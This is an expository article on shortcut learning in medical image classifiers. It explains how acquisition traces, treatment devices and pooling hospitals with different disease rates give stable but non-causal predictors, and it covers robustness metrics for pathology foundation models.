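# Stable but causally wrong predictors in medical imaging: why shortcut features survive invariance training

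## Prediction, causes and shortcuts in medical images

A diagnostic image classifier is a program that takes a medical image and returns a probability that the patient has a particular disease. Most current ones are neural networks, which developers train on thousands of past images with known diagnoses, without specifying what the disease looks like. The network learns to use whatever in the image correlates with the diagnosis, including features that have nothing to do with the disease.

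Chest X-rays give a simple example. For the standard film, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front (the posteroanterior or PA view). A patient too ill to stand is X-rayed sitting or lying down, often with a portable machine at the bedside, and the beam passes from front to back (the anteroposterior or AP view). The AP film carries a label such as "AP" or "supine", as *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) describes. It also makes the heart look too big, by 15 to 20% relative to the space around it, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence to Establish Chest X-Ray Image Recognition Model*. Sicker patients get AP films because they cannot stand, so the pattern holds at almost every hospital. In one large American dataset, Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, found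 the odds of consolidation (lung filled with fluid instead of air, as in pneumonia) to be about 3.3 times as high on AP films as on PA films. A network can therefore be right more often, across many hospitals, by raising its estimate of pneumonia whenever it detects signs of the portable machine.

### Training and scoring a classifier

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Developers pool all their images and choose a loss, a number that is small when the predicted probability is close to the true label and large when it is far off. They then adjust the network $f$ until the average loss is as small as they can make it:

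$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ its label, 1 for diseased and 0 for healthy. With enough data, as Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, explains, the result approximates the probability of the label given the input. The input is the whole image, including whatever the machine left in it.

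In an invented example, a hospital takes chest films of 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have pneumonia. Staff use the portable machine for 160 of those 200 and for 160 of the other 800. Half of the portable films (160 of 320) therefore come from patients with pneumonia, compared with 6% of the standard films (40 of 680). A white opacity in the lung, which is a real sign of disease, is visible in 70% of the patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. Within each group, it is equally common on both machines. Of the 128 patients with an opacity on a portable film, 112 (88%) have pneumonia. Of the 92 with the same opacity on a standard film, 28 (30%) do, and ERM pushes the network towards these two probabilities.

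Neither answer is a mistake in that hospital, where a network that ignored the machine would have a higher average loss. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes the general problem: if the disease is more common in one group of images than in another, a well-calibrated model has to learn a different starting probability for each group. The paper also notes that large pretrained image encoders have improved overall performance but do not solve this problem.

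An environment, or site, is a source of data within which the images and labels follow one distribution. In medical imaging it is usually a hospital, though Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) also use the word for different times, locations or experimental conditions in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. ERM does not use environments. Once developers have pooled and shuffled the films, the training procedure cannot distinguish a pattern that holds everywhere from one that holds at a single hospital.

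Researchers usually evaluate a classifier by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that it scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the invented hospital, a model that ignores the lungs and uses only the portable trace would have an AUC of 0.80. In 64% of the pairs (0.8 × 0.8), the diseased patient has the trace and the healthy one lacks it. The two patients tie in another 32%, which adds 16 percentage points. The AUC would again be 0.80 at a second hospital with the same proportions, so a test there would not reveal the problem.

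In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The pneumonia label applied to 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. Ranking the combined X-rays by hospital alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.861.

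### What causes what in an image

A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and the one for a chest film has two main routes into the image. In the first, pneumonia fills part of the lung with fluid, which absorbs more of the beam and produces a white patch. In the second, the severity of the patient's illness and the clinical workflow (which ward, what time of night, whether anyone is free to move the patient) determine which device takes the film. The device, its software and its settings leave an acquisition signature, a trace of how the image was made. Both routes affect the same pixels, so Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, treat the image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's true anatomy that also depends on the scanner and the protocol.

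In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) similarly divide the image into structures caused by the disease and features that come from something else, such as the patient's demographic group or the equipment. They call a dataset unbiased if the other features add no information about the label once the disease structures are known. The invented hospital's data fail this criterion because the opacity was the same in both groups of patients, but knowing which machine was used still changed the probability from 30% to 88%.

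The choice of X-ray machine helps predict pneumonia partly because of a confounder, a variable that influences both the label and another feature, so that the two are associated without one causing the other. Frailty is a likely confounder. An old patient with heart failure is more prone to pneumonia than a healthy adult, and also more likely to be in bed for any X-ray. Pneumonia can also affect the choice of machine more directly, because a severe case can put the patient in bed.

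"Produced by the disease" here means produced through the patient's body, which excludes effects that depend on somebody's choice of equipment or treatment. The opacity fits this definition. The portable trace could also be called an effect of the disease, but it depends on a decision by staff. If they had taken the same patient, with the same pneumonia, to the radiology department and obtained a standing film, the opacity would still be in the lung but the portable trace would be gone.

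The line is not perfectly sharp. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) lists among known shortcuts the blur that a Parkinson's tremor can cause in a brain scan. That blur meets the bodily criterion because the disease produces it, even though a radiologist might find it useless. The size of the heart's shadow on an AP film depends partly on the heart and partly on the geometry of the beam.

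In diagnosis the disease causes the image, so the classifier predicts a cause from its effect, a task that Castro, Walker and Glocker call anticausal. To test whether a task is of this kind, they ask whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing the image would not change a biopsy result, but it might change a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", because the dermatologist reached it by looking at the image. In that case the image causes the label. Labels from radiology reports, which Zech and colleagues used for all three of their hospital systems, fall between these cases, since the radiologist has read the film but may also know the blood test results.

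In machine learning, "causal feature" often means a feature that causes the label. In the first worked example of Arjovsky and colleagues, a variable $X_1$ causes the label $Y$, which in turn causes $X_2$, and only $X_1$ counts as causal. A lung opacity corresponds to $X_2$, because pneumonia causes the opacity. In diagnosis, by contrast, a causal feature is one that the disease produces.

### Four kinds of feature

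A shortcut is an image feature that predicts the label in the data but that the disease does not produce. The portable trace is one example, and Lin and colleagues collect many others, including the chest tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung and the ink that dermatologists draw around a suspicious mole. A shortcut is stable if its relation to the label is the same at all the sites observed.

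Usage varies. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) similarly defines shortcuts as predictive in the training data but not causally related to the task, and notes that authors also use "spurious correlation", "Clever Hans behavior" or "confounder" for the same thing. The best-known definition is narrower. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. By that definition, the portable trace is a shortcut only once someone finds a setting where it fails, and it does not fail at a new hospital that follows the usual bedside practice.

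Geirhos and colleagues also distinguish between a shortcut being present in the data and a network relying on it. Some networks evidently do rely on the film's projection, or on something close to it. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) reports that, for fluid around the lungs, AP films were easy for a chest X-ray model when the patient was diseased and hard when the patient was healthy, as one would expect if the AP view itself counted as evidence of disease. For another of the findings tested, AP films were hard among the diseased patients, so the reliance is not uniform.

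We can sort the features in a medical image by whether the disease produces them and whether their relation to the label is the same across sites.

| | Same relation at every site | Relation differs between sites |
|---|---|---|
| **The disease produces it** | Lung opacity in pneumonia | Ultrasound appearance of a disease that clinics scan at different stages |
| **The disease does not produce it** | Trace of a portable X-ray machine | A hospital's own metal marker on the film |

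The network is meant to use the opacity. In their survey *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) write that the relation between a disease and its biomarkers should stay consistent across hospitals, devices and populations. That is a reasonable expectation for a well-defined disease, but the ultrasound case shows how it can fail. Jones and colleagues describe regions with different referral policies, where patients are scanned early in their disease in one place and late in another, so the same condition looks systematically different by location. The difference is entirely real pathology, but a method that kept only stable features would tend to discard it. Castro and colleagues call this manifestation shift and think that correcting for it requires strong assumptions about how the sites differ.

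A familiar shortcut is the metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of a film to show left and right, which looks different from hospital to hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a network could correctly identify 99.95% of NIH films as coming from NIH. The token was among its strongest clues, though most other regions of the image also revealed the hospital. Knowing the hospital helped a lot in predicting pneumonia, because the prevalence was 34.2% at one hospital and 1.2% at the other. A model trained on films from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on films from each hospital separately. Testing at a third hospital system, in Indiana, exposed the problem, with an AUC of 0.815.

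Testing a model at another hospital may not reveal that it relies on whether an image came from a portable machine. Zech and colleagues also noted that models which exploit such features of common medical practice "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility". Stable shortcuts are hard to detect because the usual warning sign, a drop in performance at a new hospital, may not appear.

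### How "stable" came to mean "causal"

Much of the field nevertheless treats the two questions as one. The habit grew out of careful work. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) started from the fact that a causal model generally keeps predicting well when someone intervenes on its inputs or changes the environment. They proposed collecting all the models whose accuracy stays the same across settings. With high probability this collection includes the causal model, but it may include others too. Arjovsky and colleagues applied the idea to images with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which seeks features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. They described spurious correlations as ones that "do not appear to be stable properties". In 2024 Cho titled a section of lecture notes "Stable Correlations are Causal Correlations".

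Recent papers are often more careful and state as an assumption that stable features are causal. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) assumes that the label depends on causal features in the same way in every domain, and that its relation to spurious features varies. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) likewise states that IRM's success depends on spurious correlations varying across the training environments. That assumption fails for portable X-ray machines wherever hospitals share the same bedside practice. Abdelsamea and colleagues concede that it "remains largely unverified" whether current networks for medical images recover causal structure or merely stable correlations. Cho suggests calling a correlation causal if it holds in both training and testing. Under that rule, the trace of a portable X-ray machine would count as a causal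 feature of pneumonia.

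## How scanners and laboratories leave traces that models can read

A portable X-ray machine leaves traces that a radiologist can see, such as a label on the film and an enlarged heart shadow. Many other traces of how an image was acquired are too faint for anyone to notice. They enter the image at every stage between the patient and the stored file.

### Where the traces come from

A digital detector is a grid of small elements, no two of which respond exactly alike. *Web Photo Source Identification based on Neural Enhanced Camera Fingerprint* (2023) describes the consequence for photographic cameras. Flaws in manufacture make some elements slightly more sensitive than others, so every photograph from one camera carries the same faint pattern. In a common simplified model, the photograph is

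$$I = I^0 + I^0 K + \Gamma$$

where $I^0$ is the image that a perfect sensor would have recorded, $K$ is the sensor's own pattern and $\Gamma$ is other noise. To identify the camera, an investigator smooths the photograph, subtracts the smoothed version from the original and compares the remainder with the patterns of known cameras. X-ray detectors have uneven elements too. Calibration weakens their pattern but may not remove all of it.

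In computed tomography (CT), software also shapes the image. The scanner measures X-rays from many angles, and a reconstruction program calculates each slice from those measurements. The X-ray counts fluctuate at random, which creates noise. *Task-Based Optimization of Computed Tomography Imaging Systems* (2015) explains that reconstruction makes this noise correlated across the image, giving it a texture that depends on the program. One of the program's settings is the kernel, a filter that trades sharpness against noise. *Resolution-Noise Characteristics of Common FDK Filter Kernels* (2026) measured sharpness at an edge between air and acrylic, and noise in a region of plain water. It used one small-animal scanner with fixed exposure settings, so the differences came from the choice of kernel. Two hospitals with identical scanners can therefore produce images with different textures if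 they use different kernels.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners differ in magnet strength, usually 1.5 or 3 tesla. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) report that the stronger magnet gives a better signal-to-noise ratio and finer detail, but also more artefacts and more signal loss around metal implants. They show breast images from both kinds of scanner and say that nobody can tell them apart by eye.

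Pathology images are photographs of stained tissue on glass slides, and Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) describe how laboratories and scanners affect them in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures*. Staff either freeze the tissue or fix it in formalin and embed it in paraffin, and each method produces its own artefacts. They then stain it with hematoxylin and eosin, whose colour and intensity depend on the formulation and on how long each dye stays on the tissue. The scanner's calibration, resolution and magnification also affect the image, as can file compression. Howard and colleagues count differences between hospitals' patients as part of a site's signature too, so a model that recognises a hospital may be partly recognising biology.

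### Why cropping does not remove them

Some traces are confined to one part of the image. The metal token in the corner of a chest film occupies a few pixels, and a developer can crop the corner or paint over the token. A chest tube is also confined to one area, but it is harder to mask because it may cross the lung.

Stain colour, noise texture and field strength affect the whole image, including the pixels that show disease. A developer who masks everything outside the lungs still leaves the noise inside them. Removing these traces requires changing the pixels that remain, which risks altering signs of disease.

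An invented example shows how little of an image may be enough. Suppose that the noise in CT scans has a standard deviation of 10 units on one scanner and 11 on another, a difference that nobody would see. A uniform patch of tissue 50 pixels square contains 2,500 pixels. If the noise in each pixel is independent, a program can estimate the standard deviation with a standard error of about 0.14 units ($10/\sqrt{2 \times 2{,}500}$), and the scanners differ by seven times that. In a crop 10 pixels square the standard error rises to 0.7, so the evidence is weaker but still there. (Real CT noise is correlated, so the same precision would take more pixels.)

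Experiments support this, including some in photoacoustic imaging, which sends pulses of light into tissue and records the resulting sound waves. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* reports that networks reliably identified the device from corrected images, in tests with crops as small as 3 by 3 millimetres. *Detecting Spurious Correlations with Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems* (2021) removes the anatomy by selecting uniform patches from a patient's CT scan and averaging them into a 30-by-30-pixel square with no visible structure. If a classifier can still predict the diagnosis from such squares, it must be using the noise or some other effect of how the hospital scans.

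Orientation does not fit clearly into either group. Won and colleagues call it a local feature, because flipping an image changes where the tissue appears but not the tissue itself. Cropping would not remove this cue either, since any crop large enough to show the breast's outline would still show that it is upside down.

### Recognising the institution from a slide

Many measurements of how easily a program can identify an image's source use The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour slides and genetic data from more than 140 institutions. *Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2023) tested two networks on 8,579 TCGA slides, neither trained to recognise institutions. DenseNet121 had been trained on everyday photographs, and KimiaNet, which has the same structure, had been trained to classify cancer types from TCGA slides. The researchers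 passed patches of each slide through each network, kept the 1,024 numbers, or features, it computed for each patch, and trained a small second network to identify the institution from them.

Among the 24 institutions with the most slides, DenseNet121's features identified the source institution correctly 70% of the time and KimiaNet's more than 86%, compared with about 4% for random guessing. For the smaller contributors, the figures were 53% and 75%. Slides from one supplier, Indivumed, were almost perfectly identifiable with either network, perhaps because they have a purplish stain whatever the organ.

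KimiaNet's advantage suggests that training it to classify cancers also made its features more informative about institutions. Institutions sent different mixtures of cancers, which could explain some of the advantage because recognising the cancer gives a clue to the institution. But KimiaNet's features also did better within each cancer type, by 14% on average.

Howard and colleagues trained a network to recognise the site from slides of six kinds of cancer. Its average AUC for distinguishing one site from the rest ranged from 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. They then applied stain normalisation, which shifts slides' colours towards a common standard. The average AUC fell but stayed above 0.85 with every method and in every cancer. Normalisation reduced some differences in colour but left most differences in texture.

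A model that predicted the site from clinical characteristics alone, such as age and tumour stage, had an average AUC of just 0.623. Howard and colleagues also simulated a site signature by adding an artificial staining artefact to 23 of 69 slides from a single hospital. The network identified the altered slides perfectly before normalisation and with an AUC of at least 0.934 afterwards. Because real sites had shown a similar pattern, the researchers concluded that the network recognised sites mainly by technical differences rather than differences between patients.

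### The robustness index

Many developers in pathology now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on many images, usually without diagnoses. The model converts each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that simpler programs can use for various tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten of these models on patches from five cancer types and five centres. A simple classifier could identify the centre from the embeddings with 93 to 99% accuracy. Accuracy for the centre was highest with Phikon-v2, at 99%, compared with 83% for the cancer type. With an eleventh network, not counted as a foundation model because it was trained on a small dataset from a single tissue, accuracy was only 69% for the centre, but it was also low for the cancer type, at 49%.

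Those accuracies establish that the centre is recoverable, but not whether it matters more or less than the tissue in determining which images a model treats as similar. To measure this, de Jong and colleagues introduced the robustness index. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, use a revised version in their benchmark, PathoROB. It works as follows:

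1. Take a patch and find the $k$ patches with the closest embeddings, leaving out any from the same slide.
2. Count the neighbours that show the same kind of tissue but come from another centre (SO, for "same, other").
3. Count the neighbours that show a different kind of tissue but come from the same centre (OS, for "other, same").
4. Ignore neighbours that match the patch in both respects or in neither, because they do not indicate which of the two brought them close.
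5. Add up the counts over all patches $i$ and calculate

$$RI = \frac{\sum_i SO_i}{\sum_i (SO_i + OS_i)}$$

A value of 1 means that all the informative neighbours match by tissue, and 0 that they all match by centre. Here is an invented case with two patches, two hospitals and $k = 5$:

| Neighbour | Near a tumour patch from hospital A | Near a normal patch from hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tumour, A (ignored) | Normal, A (SO) |
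| 2 | Normal, A (OS) | Normal, A (SO) |
| 3 | Tumour, B (SO) | Tumour, B (OS) |
| 4 | Normal, A (OS) | Normal, A (SO) |
| 5 | Normal, B (ignored) | Tumour, A (ignored) |

The tumour patch has one SO neighbour and two OS neighbours, and the normal patch has three SO neighbours and one OS neighbour. The index is therefore 4/7, or 0.57.

The original index of de Jong and colleagues instead divides the number of neighbours with the same tissue by the number from the same centre. It excludes no neighbours and can exceed 1. In the example it would be 5/4, or 1.25. With $k = 50$, only one of the ten models they tested, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

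The PathoROB benchmark covers 28 classes of tissue from 34 centres. Kömen and colleagues tested 20 foundation models on it and found robustness deficits in all of them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) gives the range of scores as 0.463 to 0.877. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, describes one resulting error in which a classifier confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue. Further training can help, and in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) it raised the average score of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87.

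A single average can hide large differences between patches. In the example, the tumour patch alone would score 0.33 and the normal patch 0.75. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) raise this objection in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. They also point out that the index excludes any patch whose $k$ neighbours include no SO or OS cases, and that the excluded patches differ between models. On Camelyon, one of PathoROB's datasets, only 10 to 46% of patches counted towards the index, depending on the model.

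Their alternative gives every patch its own score. For each patch, it finds the five nearest SO neighbours and the five nearest OS neighbours, however far away they are, and compares their average distances $d^{SO}$ and $d^{OS}$:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{d^{OS} - d^{SO}}{d^{OS} + d^{SO}}$$

If a tumour patch lies at an average distance of 0.3 from tumour patches at other hospitals and 0.2 from normal patches at its own, the margin is (0.2 − 0.3)/(0.2 + 0.3), or −0.2. A negative margin means that the patch's distances to other patches depend more on hospital than on tissue type.

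On Camelyon, the 20 models tested had median margins from −0.44 to 0.20. Virchow2 and CONCH tied for the highest median, but 13% of patches had a margin of zero or less with Virchow2 and 22.5% with CONCH. For every model, the average margin was negative in the worst tenth of patches. A hospital choosing between models would want to know which patches those are, especially if they share a diagnosis. The method requires specifying the confounder in advance, and Grisi and colleagues used only the centre, which combines the effects of stain, scanner and everything else that differs between laboratories.

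### Whether a model uses what it can read

SpurBreast gives a clear example of a network using a global trace. Won and colleagues used breast MRI scans from a single American hospital, some from 1.5-tesla scanners and some from 3-tesla ones. In the training set, every slice with a tumour came from a 1.5-tesla scanner, and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. The validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, was arranged the same way. They selected the patients for the test set at random.

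Two standard networks reached 99% accuracy on the validation set, but only 52% and 55% on the test set. They had labelled the 1.5-tesla images as tumours and the 3-tesla images as healthy. Similar networks trained on randomly selected patients scored 77 to 82% on the test set, so the task was feasible. Ten repetitions with different patients gave similar results. Validation accuracy did not reveal the problem because the shortcut worked as well on the validation set as it had in training.

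When Won and colleagues tied the label to the patient's ethnicity instead, test accuracy was still 71 to 72%. Field strength was evidently much easier for the networks to use. But the association with field strength was perfect by design, which is unlikely in a real hospital. In their reply to reviewers, Won and colleagues described the experiments as illustrations.

Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of each foundation model while progressively strengthening the association between centre and label. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on the three datasets when the test images came from familiar centres. The margin therefore gives some indication of how vulnerable a model is to a shortcut, though a classifier built on that model will learn the shortcut only if the training data contain one.

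A readable trace can also be harmless. Ebbert and Della Corte compared seven models on prostate biopsies and found that the model whose embeddings best identified the individual slide, with 90% accuracy, was also the best at grading tissue from slides it had not been trained on. The evidence is weak because they used only nine slides, but it shows that the two abilities can coexist. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* varied the stain and the scanner in a study of soft tissue tumours, and several foundation models still performed well, particularly when training included a few slides with varied stains.

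The most direct evidence comes from Howard and colleagues, who tested networks on new patients from the training sites and on patients from sites the networks had never seen. For predicting a breast cancer patient's genetic ancestry, the AUC fell from 0.798 at familiar sites to 0.507, about chance, at unseen ones. The network had apparently been recognising hospitals with different patient populations. For HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment, performance did not differ between the two tests, even though the slides came from the same collection and their sites were just as recognisable. Of 56 characteristics that the networks could predict at familiar sites, 20 were no longer detectable at unseen ones. However, testing at new hospitals cannot expose a stable shortcut, because the shortcut works there too.

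## How a scanner trace comes to track disease at every hospital

A trace becomes a shortcut only if it predicts the label in the training data. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) trained networks to identify the patient's sex and the film's projection (AP or PA) from chest X-rays, which they did almost perfectly (AUCs of 0.9997 and 1.0). The researchers then tried to recover sex and projection using only the score that a pneumonia network gave each film. They could recover the projection but not the sex. Pneumonia was about equally common in men and women in their data (2.39% and 2.42%), so knowing the sex would not have helped the network, but the rates differed between the two projections.

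Whether a shortcut is stable depends on how the scanner trace became associated with the disease. Hospital staff create some associations when they choose a machine for a very ill patient, or treat a patient before imaging them. Researchers create others when they combine data from hospitals with different disease rates, or recruit patients and controls in different places.

### Sending sicker patients to different machines

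Staff everywhere use portable machines to X-ray patients who are too ill to stand, so the link between these machines and pneumonia probably recurs at most hospitals. Janizek and colleagues add that symptoms influence which department a patient ends up in, and that departments may use different scanners.

Infection control can have a similar effect. *Deep Convolutional Approaches for the Analysis of COVID-19 Using Chest X-Ray Images* reports that the American College of Radiology recommended portable machines during the pandemic because staff could decontaminate them easily and use them in isolation areas. A hospital that followed this advice would have X-rayed everyone with suspected COVID-19 on a portable machine, including patients who turned out not to have it. The machine's trace would then distinguish suspected cases from other patients, but would be much less useful for telling which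 suspected cases were infected.

Some traces of triage are much more local. Zech and colleagues trained a network to classify portable films from a single hospital system, Mount Sinai, by whether they came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. It classified all 5,805 ward films and all 449 emergency films in the test set correctly. Pneumonia was more common among the ward patients (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so recognising the department could help a network predict the disease. The researchers learned only afterwards that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The hospital's archive also stored the Fujifilm images with distinctive text and inverted colours, so that air looked white.

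Ward patients may well have more pneumonia than emergency patients at other hospitals too. But wards have no medical reason to use Konica Minolta equipment, and another hospital could have the two makes the other way round. Triage therefore creates both a stable shortcut (the portable film) and an unstable one (the manufacturer), and a network's training data from one hospital are not enough to distinguish them.

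*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for another single hospital, in Alicante, which took roughly equal numbers of films on machines from Philips and Imaging Dynamics. Across the training, validation and test sets combined, 344 of 53,742 Philips films (0.64%) showed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), compared with 39 of 54,344 Imaging Dynamics films (0.07%), a ninefold difference. The rates for an enlarged heart were nearly the same, at 9.2% and 8.7%. The make of machine therefore offered a strong shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung but almost none for an enlarged heart. One possible reason is that a collapsed lung is often an emergency and an enlarged heart usually is not, so urgency would affect the choice of machine only for the collapsed lung.

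Even the link between AP films and pneumonia does not hold in every dataset. Yayan found higher odds of consolidation on AP films in the NIH data, but in CheXpert, a large collection from Stanford, Janizek and colleagues found the pneumonia label on 2.1% of AP films and 3.9% of PA films. A hospital that takes many bedside films for other purposes, such as checking the position of a tube, could have a lower share of AP films that show pneumonia. A network trained on CheXpert would learn to treat the AP view as evidence against pneumonia. Janizek and colleagues' standard network had an AUC of 0.791 on new CheXpert films and 0.703 on films from another collection, MIMIC-CXR, and they suspected that projection was partly responsible for the drop. Shared clinical practice makes a stable association likely, but researchers still have to check it for each disease and dataset.

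### Traces of treatment

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and then take more X-rays to see whether the lung has expanded. Those X-rays show the drain and are still labelled "pneumothorax". Because this treatment is standard, a network can learn the same association between the drain and the label at almost any hospital.

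In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found the problem by reviewing a network's mistakes. A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) the network had missed were in patients without chest drains, then checked every pneumothorax case in the NIH test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for those without. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

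This advantage carries over to other hospitals. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained networks on CheXpert and tested them on both CheXpert and NIH films. Each test compared 300 films showing a pneumothorax with 300 that had neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The results for their largest training set were:

| Test films | All pneumothorax cases with drains | Half with drains | None with drains |
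|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| NIH | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Moving to the NIH films lowered the networks' AUC by 4 points on patients with drains and by 11 points on patients without. Whatever the networks used to recognise the treated patients transferred better than what they used for the rest. The comparison is rough, because the NIH figures varied by about 3 points between training runs and patients with drains may differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse. Still, if shortcuts always failed at new hospitals and signs of disease always transferred, one would expect the larger drop in patients with drains.

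More recent models have the same weakness. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* describes training data in which three-quarters of the pneumothorax patients and a quarter of the others had a drain. An ordinary network trained on these data had an AUC of 0.995 on test films where the drain agreed with the diagnosis. The AUC was 0.23 on films where every healthy patient had a drain and no diseased patient did, meaning that the network ranked a healthy patient above a diseased one in about 77% of pairs. A classifier built on a foundation model was likewise overconfident about patients with drains and underconfident about those without. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier work in which six models trained on both images and text also did better on films with drains.

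In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent develop a pneumothorax model in response to a clinician's request that it not depend on drains. The share of false alarms on films with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains played no role. Performance on films without drains improved in every patient group tested, which suggests that relying on drains had reduced the use of information from the lung itself.

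The association between drains and pneumothorax is stable across hospitals but not across stages of a patient's care. Zech and colleagues point out that a network relying on drains might miss pneumothorax in emergency department patients who don't have a drain yet. Comparing hospitals would not reveal this problem if each hospital's archive contained a similar mix of films from before and after treatment.

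### Pooling hospitals with different prevalence

Some associations appear only when researchers combine data from different hospitals. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 films, and 300 patients at A and 30 at B have the disease. Each hospital puts its own metal marker on every film. Within either hospital, the marker can't help identify who is ill, because every film has the same one. In the combined data, 30% of films with A's marker show the disease, compared with 3% of films with B's. Ranking the films by marker alone gives an AUC of 0.74.

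If the researchers had instead combined A with hospital C, where 600 of 1,000 patients have the disease, A's marker would have been evidence that a patient was healthy. Nothing at A would have changed. The association depends on which hospitals are combined, so there is no reason to expect it to hold at a new hospital.

Zech and colleagues tested the effect of prevalence directly. They drew five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while changing how the cases were split between the two. They then tested each network on new films from both hospitals and on films from Indiana:

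| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the difference in prevalence widened, the network appeared to perform better at the hospitals that supplied its training data, but it performed worse in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia, so the estimates in the last column are imprecise (the 95% interval for the balanced network runs from 0.645 to 0.819). But the pattern is the same in both directions, and little besides the split changed in the experiment.

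Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, studied the same problem without manipulating the prevalence. They used four public collections of chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest) and nine labels (seven findings, "any finding" and "no finding"). Natural differences in prevalence were large, with pneumothorax ranging from 0.31% of films in PadChest to 9.25% in CheXpert. For each label, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second, then tested both networks on patients from both collections.

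They divided the test patients into four groups, the diseased and the healthy at each hospital, and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy for the group with the lowest score. This measure can reveal that a network with good average accuracy misses most of the diseased patients at one hospital. Adding the second hospital's data to the training set lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%), which is surprising because half the groups came from that hospital. When they kept the training set at its original size, so that the second hospital's films replaced some of the first's, the share of settings in which accuracy fell rose to 51%.

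Compton and colleagues tested whether the networks were using the hospital to predict disease by comparing their accuracy in two groups of patients. If the disease is more common at hospital A than at B, a network that called everyone at A diseased and everyone at B healthy would be right about A's diseased patients and B's healthy ones (the "shortcut group") and wrong about A's healthy patients and B's diseased ones (the "leftover group"). Relying on the hospital should therefore raise accuracy in the shortcut group and lower it in the leftover group, whereas getting better at reading lungs should not lower it in either.

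Of the 47 settings where the second hospital had done harm, 37 showed this pattern. A network that had only become less likely to diagnose disease in any patient would instead have done better on healthy patients and worse on diseased ones at both hospitals. The test is indirect, but it makes the hospital shortcut the most likely explanation for most of the losses. Something else may have gone wrong in the other ten settings.

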